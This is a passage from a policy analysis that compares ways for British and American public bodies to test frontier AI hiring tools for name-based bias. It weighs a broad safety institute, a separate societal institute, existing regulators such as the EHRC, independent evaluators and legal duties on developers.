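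Pressure could also come from the US government. CAISI's duties include guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, and the administration has shown that it can interrupt British testing with a request. If AISI reported that American chatbots were biased, officials who regard such findings as censorship might object more strongly than the companies themselves. This is speculation, but the events of September make it a more realistic danger than a boycott by developers.

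An evaluator can reduce its exposure to retaliation by choosing what to test and when. CAISI downloaded the published weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own servers, so it could have added a bias test without asking anyone for permission. For closed models, testers can wait for the public release and test that, as in Singapore's exercise. A government that still feared retaliation could give the bias tests to a body that has no special access to lose.

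## Ways to divide the work among public bodies

Suppose a software company builds a CV-screening product on a new frontier model and sells it to 500 employers. The product passes 30% of CVs with typically British names, but only 26% of the same CVs when testers give them foreign-sounding names. If a million people with foreign-sounding names apply in a year, the gap costs about 40,000 of them a place on a shortlist:

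1,000,000 × (0.30 − 0.26) = 40,000

The gap might come from the model, from the software company's instructions to it, or from details that employers add. A government could give the job of finding it to:

- one institute with a broad remit, which tests for both weapons risks and bias;
- a new societal-impact institute that works beside the security institute;
- existing regulators and statistics agencies, with technical help from the security institute;
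- independent evaluators with public money and guaranteed access to models;
- the developer, under a legal duty that a regulator enforces.

### Who handles bias in Britain now

Kyle says his department handles bias elsewhere, though the programmes behind that claim don't appear to test frontier models. Regulators outside his department also deal with bias. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have remits that touch on AI. Three of them described their powers to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026).

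The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) is the public body most relevant to hiring. It enforces the Equality Act, which binds employers, and it can examine the data behind a system if it finds signs of discrimination. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said it lacked money more than powers. Its budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, about a quarter of what AISI gets.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, can act wherever an organisation processes personal data, including CVs. It has published guidance on bias and is gaining the power to demand technical reports from outside experts at a company's expense. It also has regular supervisory contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning but no powers over recruitment.

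None of the three can stop an AI product from going on sale, and there is no public sign that any of them tests frontier models for bias. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the same committee three weeks later that regulators mostly check compliance after release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records that he had not seen any single analysis of the gaps in AI regulation.

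So the government's claim is true of discrimination by organisations that use AI, but not of testing the models they use. In the hiring case, all 500 employers would be breaking the law if they rejected applicants because of their names, but somebody would have to notice before the law could be enforced. Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log in to work because facial recognition software didn't recognise him. He couldn't have afforded to go to court without the EHRC's support. He knew that the software had failed, whereas a rejected applicant often wouldn't.

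The EHRC might also have to pursue the employers one by one. The human rights committee warned in its final report, published in September, that the Equality Act may not cover the developer of the underlying model, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Developers can also use contracts to limit their liability.

### One institute with a broad remit

If AISI had a broad remit, it could test the model for bias shortly before or after its release. AISI already has the computing power, the contacts and a team that studies how people respond to AI, so adding bias tests would cost less than founding a new body. It would still have to recruit people who understand hiring and employment law.

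AISI would report the gap to the developer, which might fix it. If the developer refused, AISI could publish the result or tell ministers and the EHRC, but it couldn't stop the software company from selling the product.

A good result could also mislead employers. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2024 that small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, so the software company's own instructions could create a gap that AISI's test didn't find.

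The institute's independence is weak too. According to Radmore in *Government responds on governance of AI*, the government once promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. In February 2026 Narayan saw no reason to reform its design because it already had better access to unreleased models than any other body in the world, but the White House interrupted that access seven months later.

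Giving an evaluator a basis in law doesn't necessarily broaden its remit. The main American proposal, the AI Security and Innovation Act, won unanimous support in the House science committee in June 2026. It names risks to national and economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It doesn't name discrimination, although "economic security" might cover large-scale job losses.

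The committee's changes made the bill a little narrower. The first version, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), let the centre's director decide which capabilities would bring a system within its scope. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) ties the definition of those capabilities to national or economic security. It still lets the director assess any other AI system they consider relevant, so the director could choose to examine the hiring product.

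A bad result would probably not lead to enforcement. The centre would have no regulatory powers, and no federal, state or local government could use information that a developer had given the centre to regulate the developer's related activities. Even if the developer's own files showed that it knew about the gap, a civil rights agency couldn't use the centre's copy against the developer. This rule should make developers more willing to share information about weapons risks, but if the centre found a problem in hiring, the agencies that could act on it would be unable to use the information the developer had shared.

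The bill also only partly protects the centre from political pressure. The commerce secretary chooses the director, the director may publish assessments but doesn't have to, and the section expires after five years. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million a year, five times what the bill authorises, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. None of the 11 bills in the package had reached the House floor by mid-September, though Obernolte hoped for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

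A Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is broader and tougher. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy advanced systems unless they took part. The risks it lists include loss of control and weaponisation, as well as the erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Hiring bias is not listed, though an official could plausibly treat it as a threat to civil liberties. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee and has not become law.

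### A separate institute for societal impacts

A new institute could hire labour economists, sociologists and employment lawyers without taking posts from AISI's chemists. In the hiring case, it would buy the screening product as an employer would, send it pairs of CVs and publish the results alongside those for competing products. It could repeat the test after each update without the developer's permission.

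The institute would be less able to test systems before release, since developers would have little reason to invite a body that could only embarrass them. It might also find the gap but be unable to trace its cause. Bad publicity might persuade the software company to act, but only the EHRC or a court could impose a penalty.

Two institutes would also duplicate some computing, recruitment and legal work. If the new one had a quarter of AISI's budget, it would cost about £16.5 million a year, nearly as much as the whole EHRC. The government would also have to decide where to put AISI's persuasion researchers, whose work serves both security and democracy.

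Creating a separate institute for societal harms would protect the security work from political arguments about bias, but the new institute would be more exposed to them. A minister who disliked its findings could close it without weakening the country's defences against cyberattack. It would therefore need its own statute and a budget that ministers couldn't easily withdraw.

### Existing regulators with technical help

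In the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal, AISI would bring its knowledge of models to existing regulators, which know how people use AI in their sectors and what the law requires. Obernolte has described the American centre in similar terms. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he said the centre's evaluations help create a "regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators".

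In the hiring case, AISI could supply the testing software and advise on realistic prompts. The EHRC would run paired tests on the finished product, then use its powers to obtain employers' records and see who reached the interview stage. These checks would reveal a gap between groups even if the software company's instructions had caused it. The EHRC could then take enforcement action against employers.

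This would mostly happen after people had lost out on interviews. To allow earlier testing, the Ada Lovelace Institute also proposed powers to compel access to models and their training data, and to block unsafe models and products. It noted that established safety regulation typically costs more than £100 million a year and suggested that industry might have to pay fees or levies.

Statistics agencies could show how far the problem had spread. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, from which Obernolte's bill came, required the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to add questions about AI use to their surveys, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Economists could then compare hiring in industries that adopted AI with hiring elsewhere, though they probably couldn't identify which model was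 responsible.

Regulators also leave gaps between them. Stephenson said that healthcare has strong regulators that the EHRC can work with, but social security is less well regulated. She gave the example of the tax authority's attempt to find people claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of cases, the claimants had not left permanently. People with foreign-sounding names would have the same problem if the benefits agency's model wrongly picked them out.

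The EHRC would also need money to use its powers, because telling a regulator to handle bias without funding the work would do little to reduce the harm. The government said in 2025 that it would talk to regulators about their future AI capacity before its spending review, but Stephenson said that the EHRC never had that conversation.

### Independent evaluators with guaranteed access

Reuel and colleagues found that universities, non-profits and private firms already do much of the detailed bias testing. These groups could test less popular models and repeat their tests after updates if they had public money. A legal right of access would also let them examine models before release and look for the cause of any bias they find.

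In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed a related role for AISI. It would support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check whether AI systems work as their makers claim. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source and could become the industry's standard. AISI would also help set requirements for sensitive government contracts, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify firms that met them.

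They also suggest that AISI deepen its research on neglected security problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Much of their proposal is therefore a response to the danger of losing early access, and it doesn't put bias back in AISI's remit. They acknowledge that supporting the assurance industry would require a political decision to widen the mandate. They warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff and say AISI shouldn't become a research funder.

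Their certification scheme could still help with hiring. Before selling its product, the software company would commission a certified evaluator to run paired tests with realistic company details. If the evaluator found the gap, the company would have to fix it or sell without a favourable report. Large employers might then avoid the product, since they could be liable for its decisions, but smaller employers might never ask for the report.

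An evaluation firm that relies on software companies for its income has a reason to choose easy tests, because a company can take its business elsewhere after a bad result. Public funding would reduce this conflict of interest, especially if a public body chose the evaluator. Britain has an £11 million fund for innovation in AI assurance, but funding new testing methods doesn't pay for applying them to every important model.

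### A legal duty on developers

A law could instead require the developer to test for the gap before release, using paired tests and a prescribed method, and to give the results to a regulator. The regulator could order a correction, impose a fine or delay the release. The software company would have a similar duty to retest after adding its own instructions.

Having developers run the tests gives the testers the best access, because they already have the model, and makes the company that can fix the problem pay for most of the work. But developers have an interest in passing, and if they could choose their own prompts, they could leave out the details about the employer that exposed bias in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. The regulator would need enough specialists to set the method and repeat some tests itself. The EU's Code of Practice has a related weakness because it largely lets developers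 decide whether to test for discrimination.

Two British parliamentary committees proposed new regulators in autumn 2026. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the business committee's regulator could demand independent checks of developers' safety claims. Under the committee's plan, AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the regulator would enforce their decision. Ministers could therefore decide that hiring bias is an acceptable risk.

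The human rights committee's proposal would cover hiring more clearly. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee wants every company in the supply chain to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, with duties that depend on the company's role and the seriousness of the risk. High-risk systems would need approval in advance, and an independent oversight body could investigate companies and punish those that broke the rules.

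The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should become independent of its department but shouldn't become a regulator. The business committee's plan would also keep AISI separate from regulation, and developers may speak more openly to AISI's researchers if those researchers can't fine them.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. The Act targets catastrophes, so it probably wouldn't cover the hiring gap. The same approach could cover discrimination if legislators added it to the list of risks.

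Britain has not yet accepted such a duty. When Narayan announced new protections against AI threats in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that they contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that on 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, named oversight by independent experts as one of four necessary guardrails. He was describing a principle and not a bill, though it could eventually lead to a legal duty.

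### Choosing between them

The ratings in this table are for the hiring case. For biological weapons, AISI's expertise and access would count for much more.

| Arrangement | Access to the model | Expertise | Power to act | Independence | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad institute | Early, but voluntary | Strong on models, weaker on hiring | None | Weak while it is part of a department | Lowest |
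| Separate societal institute | Mostly after release | Strong on hiring | None without a new law | Depends on its statute | Moderate |
| Existing regulators with help | Mostly after release | Strong on the law and employers | Strong over employers, doubtful over developers | Fairly strong | Moderate to high |
| Independent evaluators | Early only if the law guarantees it | Strong on bias testing | A lost sale or certificate | Depends on who pays | Moderate |
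| Duty on developers | Complete for the developer, by legal right for the regulator | Strong on models, weaker on hiring | Strong | Weak for the developer, stronger for the regulator | High for the regulator, though developers pay for most tests |

No arrangement does well on every criterion, but a government can combine them. For hiring, the best combination is probably to require developers and software companies to test before release or sale, and to fund the EHRC well enough to check finished products and employers' records. The developer could correct a fault in the model once, for all 500 employers. The EHRC could catch a gap that appeared only after a company had changed its instructions to the model, and it could act against employers that ignored the problem.

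This combination would let AISI concentrate on security, apart from lending its tools and some advice. But a new duty needs legislation, which could take years. Paired tests of the most widely used screening products could begin without a new law, because the EHRC already has power over employers and AISI already provides Inspect for free. However, the EHRC lacks the money to hire people to run the tests.
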